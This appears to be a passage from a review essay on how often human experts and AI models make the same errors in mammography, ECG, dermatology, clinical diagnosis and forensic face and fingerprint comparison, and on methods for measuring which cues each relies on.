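The counts still indicate where human effort would be useful. Technicians would have to search about 310 two-week recordings to find one patient whose critical arrhythmia the model had missed. Checking the events the model had flagged would take far less work and could remove many of its false alarms.

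Other researchers have studied only the cases on which people and a model disagree. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) began with 1,829 mammography exams that radiologists had read in earlier studies. They selected 15 cancers that a model missed and at least one radiologist caught, and 11 that the model caught and at least one radiologist missed. Fourteen radiologists then described what they saw in these exams.

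The cancers the model missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the original radiologists missed. The fourteen radiologists were also more likely to see no lesion in the exams the model had missed (29% of ratings) than in those the original radiologists had missed (16%). Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that the original radiologists had overlooked cancers that were often fairly large, whereas the model had picked up some of its missed cancers but scored them too low for the woman to be recalled.

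Ten of the 11 cancers that radiologists missed came from one centre, in Padua, so the difference in size may partly reflect that centre's patients or readers. A cancer could also count as missed by radiologists even if only one of several readers had failed to recall it. Because van Winkel and colleagues selected cases for disagreement and left out the cancers that everyone missed, their study cannot measure overlap. A routing rule also could not easily use the size difference, because it would need the size of a tumour that the model had not reported.

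Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two models on cancers that both radiologists in a double-reading programme had missed. Any cancer a model finds in this set would be a gain from adding it as another reader. But because the set contains only human errors, it cannot show which of the model's errors people would catch.

### Shared misses on mammograms

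The most informative counts come from women who had already had cancer in one breast. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, identified 454 women at a Seoul hospital who later developed cancer in the other breast. They ran a commercial program on the last mammogram before each diagnosis and compared its result with the radiologists' original report. A detection by the program counted only if it marked the cancer's location.

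| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program found it | 205 | 66 | 271 |
| Program missed it | 38 | 145 | 183 |
| Total | 243 | 211 | 454 |

Jung and colleagues emphasise the 66 cancers that only the program found, but the 145 that neither found matter just as much for routing. Of the 454 cancers, the program missed 183 and the radiologists missed 211. If these misses were independent, both would have missed about 183 × 211 / 454 = 85 cancers. The actual number was 1.7 times as large, and the correlation between their misses (phi), calculated from the published counts, is about 0.54. Radiologists found 54% of all the cancers but only 21% of those the program missed.

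Some of these cancers were not visible on a mammogram. Doctors found them with ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and the researchers then went back to the most recent mammogram from the preceding year. Jung and colleagues do not say how many of the 145 were invisible. If half were, leaving them out would lower phi to about 0.39. Phi would reach zero only if about 133 were invisible. The overlap may therefore come from a mixture of two groups, one in which nobody could have seen the cancer and one in which people and the program failed more independently.

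The reason makes little difference to a hospital deciding which mammograms to send to a radiologist, because a radiologist looking at the same image cannot find a cancer that isn't visible in it. Ultrasound or MRI might find it, so a rule for these women would also need to decide who gets another test.

The shared misses were found partly because women at this hospital routinely had ultrasound along with their mammograms. In ordinary screening, many such misses would have gone uncounted. Jung and colleagues note that the radiologists and the model both missed 32% of cancers in their series, compared with 8% in an earlier multinational study of screening mammograms. Their patients also had denser breasts, which make cancers harder to see.

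The radiologists usually had ultrasound results when they assessed the mammograms, and they could compare earlier images too, while the program analysed each exam by itself. This extra information should have helped them find cancers that the program missed. *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment* reports that radiologists agreed with pathology more often than a program did on lesions classed as "invisible", and that their agreement improved when they had earlier mammograms or knew the patient's symptoms. The overlap in the Seoul series was still high, which suggests that the extra information did little to offset the difficulty that the images posed for both the radiologists and the program.

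The program's scores also suggest that it and the radiologists tended to have difficulty with the same cancers. It was usually less certain about cancers that only it found, which had a median score of 33 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 81 for cancers that the radiologists also found.

One feature did distinguish the cancers that only radiologists found. Of the 38 women with these cancers, 68% had previously had a tumour removed by surgery that kept the breast, compared with 41% of the women whose cancers only the program found. Relying on radiologists instead of the program for women who had this surgery would not have found more cancers, although the idea seems reasonable because the program was designed for women without surgical scars. It would have found the 26 cancers in this group that only radiologists caught, but missed the 27 that only the program caught. A feature can therefore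 be common among cases that only the model gets wrong without marking a group in which people do better.

False alarms overlapped much less than missed cancers. Jung and colleagues also ran the program on the mammograms of 454 women who had no recurrence, and it wrongly marked 28. Radiologists had read 25 of those 28 as negative, so they could have corrected most of the false alarms. However, they would also have dismissed 66 of the 271 cancers that the program found.

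Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how common cancer is. Half of the women in the study had cancer, but Jung and colleagues put the yearly risk for survivors at 0.3% to 1.0%. Suppose 1,000 survivors have mammograms and five have cancer. At the study's rates, the program would mark about three of the cancers and raise 61 false alarms. Radiologists who reviewed only the marked exams would clear about 55 of the false alarms and dismiss about one cancer. The radiologists' and program's errors can thus overlap heavily on cancers but little on healthy women.

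British readers also tended to miss the cancers that a program failed to locate. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, used test sets that the National Health Service uses to check the skills of its mammogram readers. The study covered 328 cancerous lesions and 1,258 readers. The average reader missed 17% of the lesions. The program failed to mark 13 of them anywhere, and the median human error rate on those 13 was 62.6%. If the program's errors and the readers' errors were unrelated, that rate should have been close to 17%.

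At the recall threshold its maker recommends, the program missed 41 lesions, including these 13. It marked the other 28 in the right place but scored them too low. Taib and colleagues do not report a typical human error rate for these 28, but they describe one example, a 17 mm distortion of the breast tissue that the program scored at 7 when the threshold was 10. Only 9% of readers missed it. This fits van Winkel and colleagues' suggestion that the program sometimes detects a cancer but scores it too low. One example is not enough to establish a pattern, but if it held more widely, people could correct many of the program's errors just below the threshold and few of those on lesions it did not mark.

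Scoring whole breasts can also hide a miss. In one exam, the program missed an 8 mm cancer but gave the breast a score of 47 because of a different spot. Counted by breast, this is a success because the woman would be recalled, but counted by lesion, it is an error that 37% of readers would have avoided. A hospital has to decide which count it needs before it can say how many errors its readers and program share.

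Jung et al., Taib et al. and van Winkel et al. all tested versions of the same commercial program, Lunit INSIGHT MMG. The agreement among their results is therefore evidence about that program. A program trained on different images might share fewer of the radiologists' misses.

### Hard skin images and written cases

Researchers can start with the models' errors to find images that are difficult for everyone. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five neural network designs to classify magnified photographs of skin lesions into eight types. All the networks misclassified the same 823 images. When the researchers randomly shuffled each network's errors among the images, the networks usually had no more than three misclassified images in common.

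Cino and colleagues tested whether the networks had failed together simply because they had learned from the same data. They asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, to diagnose 190 difficult images and 80 control images that all the networks had classified correctly. The dermatologists got 66.2% of their diagnoses right on the control images but only 29.6% on the difficult ones, where they also agreed less with one another. Something about the difficult images, and not just the networks' shared training, must have made them hard.

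Blur explains some of this, but probably not most of it. The dermatologists flagged 18 of the 270 images as poor. Even if all 18 were in the difficult group, they would make up less than a tenth of it, too few to account for a gap of 37 percentage points. Wrong reference labels are unlikely to be the main cause either. Cino and colleagues could trace the label's source for 254 of the difficult images, and tissue analysis had confirmed 245 of those labels.

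The design exaggerates the overlap that a hospital would see with one network, because it compares images that every network got wrong with images that every network got right and leaves out those on which the networks disagreed. Even on the images that every network got wrong, the dermatologists were right in three of every ten assessments, so the errors did not overlap completely.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) covers far more clinicians and diseases. It used 2,133 short written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. The researchers asked five large language models to each list the five most likely diagnoses for every case.

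The models' lists omitted the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Zöller and colleagues present this as evidence that people and models make different kinds of errors, and it shows that physicians could correct many of the models' misses. But physicians named the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so they did worse on the cases that the models missed. The best model and an individual physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their errors were independent. The published percentages imply a correlation (phi) of about 0.3 between physician and model errors, for both the best and the worst model.

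The best model's errors overlapped more with those of physician groups than with those of individual physicians, with phi rising to about 0.4. Combining the answers of five physicians reduced their misses from 49% of cases to 22%. The models named the correct diagnosis in 31% to 51% of the cases that an individual physician missed, but in only 17% to 32% of those that a group missed. This is probably because combining answers cancels out individual lapses and gaps in knowledge, so the remaining errors are mainly on cases that are hard for everyone. Researchers who compare a model with a panel may therefore find more overlap than a hospital would see with one physician.

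Even when a physician and a model both missed the diagnosis, they often gave different wrong answers. Two models were more likely to make the same mistake than a physician and a model were. Arbitration could use such disagreements between physician and model, but a routing rule could not.

The models in this study included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. A newer model would presumably miss fewer of these diagnoses, but that would not show which of its remaining errors physicians would catch. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value, which could explain why physicians did worse than they usually do in practice.

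### Overlap and the room for improvement

A high phi can still leave a fair amount of room for routing. The table shows four sets of results with enough data to calculate both phi and an oracle router's gain over the better of the person and the model. The figures for Zöller and colleagues are approximate and refer to an individual physician and the best model.

| Study | Shared errors | Expected if independent | Phi | Model's errors the person got right | Oracle's gain (percentage points) |
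|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sau and colleagues | 0 of 57 | 1.5 | −0.20 | 8 of 8 | 14 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 3 of 46 | 1.6 | 0.21 | 6 of 9 | 11 |
| Zöller and colleagues | 24% | 17% | 0.30 | 30% | 10 |
| Jung and colleagues (cancers only) | 145 of 454 | 85 | 0.54 | 38 of 183 | 8 |

Phi varies widely, but the oracle's gain falls only from 14 points to 8. In the mammography series, radiologists caught a small share of the program's misses, but the program missed so many cancers that this still amounted to 38 women. When a model is very accurate, people can add little even if their errors rarely overlap with the model's. In the study of two-week ECG recordings, only about 0.3% of patients had a critical arrhythmia that the model missed and technicians caught, so sending cases back to technicians could not have improved detection by more than that.

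## How far errors overlap in forensic comparison

In forensic comparison, an examiner judges whether two faces, fingerprints, fired bullets or handwriting samples come from the same source, and answers "same", "different" or "inconclusive". Wrongly answering "different" can lose investigators a lead, but an innocent person can go to prison over a wrong "same". The two errors should therefore be counted separately, although much of the research combines them into one measure of accuracy.

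Forensic comparison has a stronger reference standard than most of medicine. Researchers can photograph one person twice or take two prints from one finger, so they know the right answer before anyone attempts the comparison. Although this works for both faces and fingerprints, most studies that test people and algorithms on the same comparisons use faces.

### Averaging a person's judgement with a machine's

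Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, examined when a person and a face recognition network together outperform the better of the two alone. They used an existing test of 84 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person twice. The 73 people who had taken it included 27 forensic face examiners and 32 students. Participants saw each pair for 30 seconds, without the network's answer, and rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that it showed one person or two. The network, from 2015, gave each pair a similarity score. Phillips and colleagues rescaled these scores to the range of the human ratings and averaged the two, a method they call fusion.

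The study measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher "same" score than a randomly chosen pair of different people, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.947, higher than most people's. AUC does not depend on the threshold for calling a pair "same", so it does not measure how often a person or a network would implicate the wrong person.

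The gain from fusion is the AUC of the averaged scores minus the AUC of the better partner. It fell as the gap in accuracy between the person and the network grew, with a correlation of −0.90. People whose AUC was up to 0.092 below the network's still improved the result, but those further below usually made it worse. Phillips and colleagues turned this into a selective fusion rule:

- If the person's AUC is within 0.092 of the network's, average their scores.
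- Otherwise, use the network's score alone.

The selective rule gave an average AUC of 0.969, compared with 0.962 when everyone's ratings were averaged with the network's. Its main benefit was avoiding low scores. Averaging everyone's ratings with the network's produced 18 combinations that were less accurate than the network alone (AUC 0.947), the worst with an AUC of 0.874, while the selective rule produced none.

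Phillips and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.092 because it gave the best average for these same people and pairs, so the rule's advantage would probably be smaller with new ones. They repeated the analysis on a 20-pair test that Phillips and other colleagues had published in 2018, with 184 people and a newer network. The best threshold there was 0.188, about twice as large, so a police force could not simply adopt either figure.

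The correlation of −0.90 is also less surprising than it looks. For everyone less accurate than the network, the better partner's AUC is always the network's 0.947. Among these people, the correlation therefore means only that more accurate people contribute more useful ratings.

How far below the network a person can be and still help should depend on how much their errors overlap. A simple model shows why. Suppose both sets of scores contain the same amount of random error. Let d be the distance between the average scores for same-person and different-people pairs, measured in standard deviations of that error, and let ρ be the correlation between the person's errors and the machine's. Averaging then beats a more accurate machine if:

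d(person) / d(machine) > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1

With a machine AUC of 0.947, a person with an AUC of 0.75 would help if their errors were uncorrelated, but would need an AUC of about 0.88 if the correlation were 0.5. The observed limit was 0.855, which is consistent with partly overlapping errors. This inference is rough because ratings from 1 to 5 and a network's similarity scores are unlikely to contain equal amounts of error.

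The selective rule determines whose judgments to combine with the machine's. Anyone within the threshold has to judge every pair, and the network decides every pair in place of anyone outside it. A police force could use the rule to assign staff, but not to choose which pairs of photographs to send to a person.

### Whether people and networks confuse the same faces

The 2018 test compared forensic examiners with super-recognisers, people who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. Hahn, Tang and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (2022) and found a median AUC of 0.93 for examiners and 0.83 for super-recognisers. With only 13 super-recognisers, the difference was not statistically significant. The most accurate network had an AUC of 0.958. The scores were similar, but they did not show whether the examiners, super-recognisers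 and network made the same mistakes.

In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) examined the mistakes made on an international proficiency test for forensic laboratories. The test had 20 pairs of photographs, 13 of the same person and seven of different people. Average AUC was 0.91 for 16 examiners, 0.88 for 37 super-recognisers, 0.88 for ten networks and 0.76 for novices.

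The two groups of experts made different errors. Super-recognisers leaned towards answering "same", and nearly a third of their errors were highly confident "same" answers to pairs of different people. No examiner made that mistake. Examiners answered "inconclusive" to 9% of pairs and spent an average of 8.7 hours on the test, compared with 0.3% and 1.1 hours for super-recognisers. If a police force measured how far a network's errors overlap with those of its examiners, it could not assume the same overlap with super-recognisers.

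Towler and colleagues then compared how people and networks ranked the pairs by similarity. For pairs showing the same person, the rankings agreed somewhat, with an average correlation of 0.27. For pairs showing different people, the correlation was −0.19, so people tended to see less similarity in the pairs that the networks ranked as most similar. If this were generally true, people would be well placed to catch a network's false matches.

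Seven pairs are too few to show whether the people's and networks' rankings are related. Two unrelated rankings of seven items will often have a correlation as strong as 0.4 or −0.4 by chance. Averaging over many people and ten networks doesn't solve the problem, because they all judged the same seven pairs.

A larger comparison, by contrast, found that people and networks tended to find the same face pairs difficult, though far from always. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial networks on 700 pairs from four face-matching tests, about 260 of them showing different people. They correlated each network's confidence scores with the share of people who judged each pair correctly. The average correlation was 0.41 for same-person pairs and 0.27 for pairs of different people. The networks' scores correlated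 much more strongly with one another, at 0.72 and 0.57 respectively. *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* likewise found significant correlations between people's and a network's judgements of identical twins in most of its conditions.

Neither Hancock and colleagues nor Towler and colleagues counted how often a person and a network were both wrong, and little can be inferred about this from a correlation between their scores when one of them rarely errs. The best network that Hancock and colleagues tested made six errors on the 700 pairs, while people were right about 70% of the time. Even an oracle router could therefore have improved on that network's accuracy by less than one percentage point. In one of the six cases, the network had failed to find the face in the photograph, an error a person could easily have corrected.

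Towler and colleagues found that averaging an expert's ratings with a network's gave AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99, and almost always beat averaging two experts or two networks. They attribute this to differences in how people and networks represent faces. But part of the gain may arise simply because a network's finely graded scores break ties between people's coarse ratings, which can raise AUC even if people and networks rely on the same cues.

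### Real and synthetic photographs

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, June 2026) reports a more direct measure of error overlap, but for a different task. Participants judged whether a photograph was real or AI-generated, not whether two images had the same source. The images were of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. The set contained 200 real photographs and 1,200 synthetic versions of them from six image generators. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged 20 images, and four language models that accept images as well as text judged all 1,400.

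People were right 64.8% of the time and erred about equally often on real and synthetic images. The models never called a real photograph synthetic, but they missed 42% to 68% of the synthetic images. The correlation between people's and a model's record of right and wrong answers was 0.26 to 0.34, depending on the model, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between two models. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images, about four times as many as independent errors would produce, so adding more models would have recovered relatively few of these misses.

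Tan and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between human and model errors, which they describe as largely uncorrelated but which is similar to the correlation between physicians and language models on written cases. They report that the majority of people and the majority of models were both wrong on 15.2% of images, only the models on 18.8%, and only the people on 10.4%. If every image had a clear majority on both sides and errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 9%.

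The true overlap may be higher still. The correlations cover 999 images, and the synthetic ones had fewer than two human judgements each on average, so one person's lapse or lucky guess could determine whether people were counted as right about an image. Such noise lowers a correlation. It affects the models much less, because their settings made their answers nearly repeatable. The gap between 0.3 and 0.7 therefore reflects noise as well as any difference in cues.

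Guesswork also inflates the number of model errors that people appear able to correct. On images from the hardest generator, Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the models caught an average of 5.9% and people caught 48.5%. Random guessing would also catch about half of the images the models missed. People did better than guessing, since they called only 35.8% of real photographs synthetic. But if an insurer let people overrule the models whenever the models accepted a photograph, they would catch about half of these fakes and reject more than a third of the genuine photographs.

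The models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced them and may detect more synthetic images, but they also have to detect images from newer generators.

### Look-alikes from database searches

Researchers chose the pairs in most of these tests, but in police work an algorithm often chooses them by searching a database for the faces or fingerprints most similar to the one under investigation. If the right person is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and the reviewer sees the ones most likely to be mistaken for a match.

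After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and circulated it through Interpol. A computer at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) searched millions of prints and returned 20 candidates, one of whom was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's, and a second examiner and a unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and a court-appointed expert also concluded that the print was his. Spanish police then traced it to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011).

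The inspector general's earlier report, *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), found that ten points in the Madrid print were generally consistent with both Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints. Daoud's prints were not in the database, but the search found Mayfield's, an unusually close non-match. The program only ranked candidates and did not declare a match, so this was not strictly a shared error, but the similarity that put Mayfield on the list also misled four experienced examiners.

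The similarity between the prints was only one cause of the error. After finding the ten points, the FBI examiners began to see further details in the blurred print that weren't there, because Mayfield's print suggested them. They also explained away differences, including the whole upper left part of the print. The inspector general concluded that more rigorous work could have prevented the error.

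Even a weak correlation between an algorithm's measure of similarity and a person's can make search results hard for people to judge. Suppose both measures follow a normal distribution. Among a million strangers, the one the algorithm ranks first will be about 4.9 standard deviations more similar than average by the algorithm's measure. Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 for pairs of different people. At that correlation, the top-ranked stranger will on average be 4.9 × 0.27 = 1.3 standard deviations more similar than average by the person's measure, which is closer than nine in ten strangers. The true correlation may well be higher, because the researchers who built the tests behind that figure picked strangers who looked alike, and a narrow range of similarity tends to lower a correlation.

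White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on the results of face recognition searches. The software, which checks Australian passport applications for fraud, searches more than a million passport photographs and lists the eight most similar to the applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant or report that nobody matched. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work were right on 48% of lists, no better than untrained participants. Specialist examiners were right on 69%.

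In an older experiment, people made errors on only 30% of line-ups of ten faces that researchers had assembled by hand. Some of the difference arose because the passport photographs were taken years apart. But the time between photographs should matter mainly when the applicant is in the list, and people also did badly when the applicant was absent. White and colleagues therefore suggest that the software had found more convincing look-alikes. They did not test the same people on randomly chosen strangers, so the experiment does not measure how much harder the software's search made the task.

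Fingerprint studies suggest that false positives are concentrated in a few comparisons. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) describes a study in which 156 examiners each received 100 pairs of prints. Hicklin and colleagues had obtained the comparison prints by searching an FBI database, yet examiners wrongly answered "same" in only 0.2% of their responses to pairs from different people. Koehler and Liu instead examined a mandatory proficiency test containing two pairs of close non-matches, which are prints from different sources that share many features. False positives made up 15.9% of the responses to one pair and 28.1% of the responses to the other, according to Duke Law's *fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020).

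Both results can be right if examiners easily dismiss most of the candidates a search returns but many examiners mistake the same few for matches. An average error rate is then a poor guide to the risk of a case like Mayfield's. Such cases may also become more common as databases grow, because, as *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* points out, a larger database is more likely to contain a close non-match.

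An audit should draw its pairs from the algorithm's own searches, because pairing each face or print with one from a random stranger would overstate how many of the algorithm's false matches people could catch. *Selecting police super-recognisers* similarly used face recognition software to choose the look-alikes in its tests.

People may be much better at correcting the opposite error, in which an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* explains that such failures often have causes a person can recognise, such as a mask, an injury or a poor image. A false match is more likely to involve two people who look alike. The same article notes that earlier work on teams of people and algorithms did not consider the two errors separately, and that the benefit found in that work probably came mainly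 from correcting missed matches. If so, human review may do least to correct the errors that put innocent people at risk. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* describes how seeing the algorithm's verdict first can bias reviewers' own, so reviewers who see it first may do worse still.

### Missing comparisons for fingerprints, firearms and handwriting

No published study of fingerprints, firearms or handwriting appears to score examiners and an algorithm on the same comparisons and report how often both were wrong. The closest work on fingerprints is on an earlier step, deciding whether a mark is clear enough to use. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a model that made these decisions about as accurately as examiners did, but similar accuracy does not show how often the model and the examiners were wrong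 about the same marks.

Studies of handwriting and firearms have focused on examiners' own error rates, and researchers disagree about how to calculate them. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, discusses a test in which 86 handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers. In 114 of those decisions (3.1%), they wrongly attributed the samples to the same writer. Kukucka argues that inconclusive answers should be left out of the total, which raises the rate to 3.6%.

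How auditors treat inconclusive answers would matter even more in a paired audit. In the study by Towler and colleagues, face examiners tended to answer "inconclusive" on the comparisons that super-recognisers often got wrong. Leaving those answers out would remove many of the hardest cases and probably understate the overlap. Counting them as correct would credit the examiner with catching an algorithm's false match when the examiner had only declined to decide. Auditors would do better to report inconclusive answers as a separate outcome.

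Some of the records needed for such an audit may already exist. Undark (2026) describes a crime laboratory that gives its firearm examiners test samples with known answers, disguised as ordinary casework. Researchers could run an algorithm on the same samples and compare its errors with those of the examiners, who would have worked without its advice or knowing they were being tested.

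## Measuring which cues people and models rely on

A paired audit counts the errors a person and a model share, but it doesn't explain them. If researchers knew which cues the person and the model relied on, they might be able to predict errors on kinds of cases nobody has scored yet, such as images from a new scanner. But even a good measurement of cues may reveal little about errors.

### Removing a cue

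If removing a cue changes an answer, the answer probably depended on that cue. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) used this idea to compare radiologists with neural networks on mammograms. They blurred the images, which removes fine detail but leaves larger shapes, and analyzed two kinds of cancer separately. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks, so blurring hides them easily. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses and distortions of the breast tissue, cover a larger area.

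Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams and judged whether each breast contained cancer. Each radiologist saw each exam at one of nine levels of blur, chosen at random, with the lowest level being no blur. They read each exam only once because a second reading would not have been independent of the first. Five networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, judged every exam at every level.

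The radiologists had therefore judged only one in nine of the possible combinations of exam and blur. Makino and colleagues estimated the rest with a logistic model:

probability that reader r calls breast n malignant = σ(b(g) + μ(n) + γ(s, g) + ν(r, g))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The four terms are:

- b(g), the general tendency to call lesions of type g malignant
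- μ(n), how suspicious this particular breast looks
- γ(s, g), the effect of blur level s on lesions of type g
- ν(r, g), the reader's own leaning on lesions of type g

The term of interest, γ, measures the effect of blur separately from differences between exams and readers. Makino and colleagues also measured how well the answers separated cancers from other cases at each level of blur.

Blurring the images made both the radiologists and the networks worse at detecting microcalcifications, so that result could not show whether they used different cues. On soft tissue lesions, blurring made the networks worse but had almost no effect on the radiologists. Makino and colleagues concluded that the networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored.

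To find out where that detail was, they asked seven radiologists to mark up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. They then blurred only the marked regions, only the rest of the image, or everything. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the rest of the image lowered the networks' performance about as much as blurring everything, and blurring the marked regions lowered it less. So the networks seemed to use detail scattered across the breast. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the marked regions usually cover only a small part of a mammogram.

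Blurring also makes an image unfamiliar to a network that has only seen sharp ones. Makino and colleagues tested for this effect by training new networks on blurred images. These networks still did worse on blurred microcalcifications, so the blur had removed information they needed. On soft tissue lesions, they separated cancers from other cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. The original networks may have relied on fine detail they didn't need for these lesions, or they may have made errors because blurred images were unfamiliar. Radiologists would avoid either kind of failure, but only the first involves a difference in cues.

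The difference on soft tissue lesions disappeared when Makino and colleagues analysed all the cancers together. In a hypothetical case, blur lowers radiologists' accuracy by 20 points on microcalcifications and not at all on soft tissue lesions, while it lowers networks' accuracy by 10 points on each. If the two kinds are equally common, radiologists and networks both lose 10 points overall and look equally sensitive to blur. But separating the groups left little data, because only 62 of the 1,440 breasts contained cancer, and about 30 of those had soft tissue lesions.

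A removal experiment also needs to account for changes that the removal didn't cause, since a reader may give a different answer on seeing the same image again. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that rate edited images, compares the effect of each cue with the change in ratings after an irrelevant "sham" alteration and the change when the model rates 200 unaltered samples again. Without such baselines, researchers who measure the average size of a change will always find some effect, because random changes in either direction count as positive.

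Makino and colleagues tested networks from 2019, so their results may not apply to newer models. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a newer model has become more like people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested vision models on how they group the elements of an image. One model, SigLIP, was more accurate than people, but its answers had a correlation of only 0.53 with how easy people found each item. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correlation was 0.81.

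Patients sometimes blur a mammogram by moving, and the experiment suggests that a hospital using these networks might route blurred exams to radiologists. The radiologists should cope better with soft tissue lesions, but they would also miss microcalcifications. The hospital would need to know whether radiologists were right about the exams that the networks got wrong, which Makino and colleagues did not report.

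### Modelling cue weights

Researchers can also leave the cases as they are and estimate how much each cue contributes to a reader's answers. Psychologists have long done this with the lens model, named for Egon Brunswik's idea that a judge sees the state of the world only through cues, as if through a lens. They fit one linear formula that predicts the truth from the cues and another that predicts the judge's answers from the same cues. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives the equation that connects them:

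r(a) = G × R(e) × R(s) + C × √(1 − R(e)²) × √(1 − R(s)²)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r(a), achievement | Correlation between the judge's answers and the truth |
| R(e), predictability | How well the cues predict the truth |
| R(s), consistency | How well the cues predict the judge's answers |
| G, matching | Correlation between the predictions of the two formulas |
| C, unmodelled agreement | Correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained |

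The same equation describes agreement between a person and a model if the model's answers take the place of the truth:

r(person, model) = G × R(person) × R(model) + C × √(1 − R(person)²) × √(1 − R(model)²)

G now measures how similarly the two use the listed cues. C is positive if both respond to something missing from the list, or if both combine the listed cues in the same non-linear way.

The equation shows why agreement alone is weak evidence that a person and a model use cues in the same way. Suppose C is zero and their answers have a correlation of 0.51. They may use the cues almost identically (G = 0.9), with the model applying its formula consistently (R = 0.95) and the person inconsistently (R = 0.6). Or both may be consistent (R = 0.95) but use the cues quite differently (G = 0.57). The first possibility is realistic, because *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) reports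 that linear formulas fit human judgements well but people apply their weights inconsistently, especially when there are many cues, and that language models are often more consistent.

Some apparent inconsistency may reflect private information. If a physician admits patients who take blood thinners but the list of cues omits the drug, the formula will treat those decisions as noise. A low R(person) can therefore mean that the physician is careless or knows something important that the list leaves out.

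In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used a simpler measure to compare language models with organisations. They estimated each side's cue weights from its decisions, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. On 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial, with 45 yes-or-no cues, the similarity between the court and ten models ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Models whose weights were closer to the court's predicted its decisions better, with a correlation of 0.85 between similarity and accuracy.

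The relationship was much weaker on a set of German credit decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 9% of applicants as good risks and was 53.5% accurate, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good risks and was 48.3% accurate. Models with similar accuracy can therefore make very different decisions, though both models here were close to guessing.

Cosine similarity can also exaggerate differences. If two cues nearly always occur together, a person may use only one and a model only the other. Their weights will have a similarity of zero, but the person and the model will give nearly the same answers and make nearly the same errors. G handles this case better because it compares predictions instead of weights.

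### Information a model contains and information it uses

These methods require a list of cues. A network that reads raw signals has no such list, so researchers look for familiar cues among the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features* (Attia, Lerman and Friedman, 2021) does this for two networks that estimate a patient's age or sex from an ECG. For 100,000 recordings, it compares 640 of these numbers from each network with 245 human-defined measurements, such as wave heights and the time between heartbeats.

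They first tried to predict the networks' answers from the human-defined measurements, fitting the formulas on half of the recordings and testing them on the other half. Linear formulas explained 57% of the variation in the age network's answers and 49% in the sex network's. Small neural networks, which can combine the measurements in more complicated ways, explained 70% and 69%.

Attia and colleagues then reconstructed individual measurements from the networks' internal numbers. The reconstruction explained up to 86% of the variation in the height of the largest upward spike in a heartbeat. They concluded that the networks mostly use features that people would recognise, along with some new ones.

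Attia and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the part they could not explain. The networks may have found patterns that nobody has defined, the human definitions may be imprecise, or the networks may have learned false associations from their training data. A more powerful formula might also have explained more. The study compared the networks with a set of human-defined measurements, and no cardiologist estimated anyone's age or sex, so it cannot show how a person and a network would weight the same measurements.

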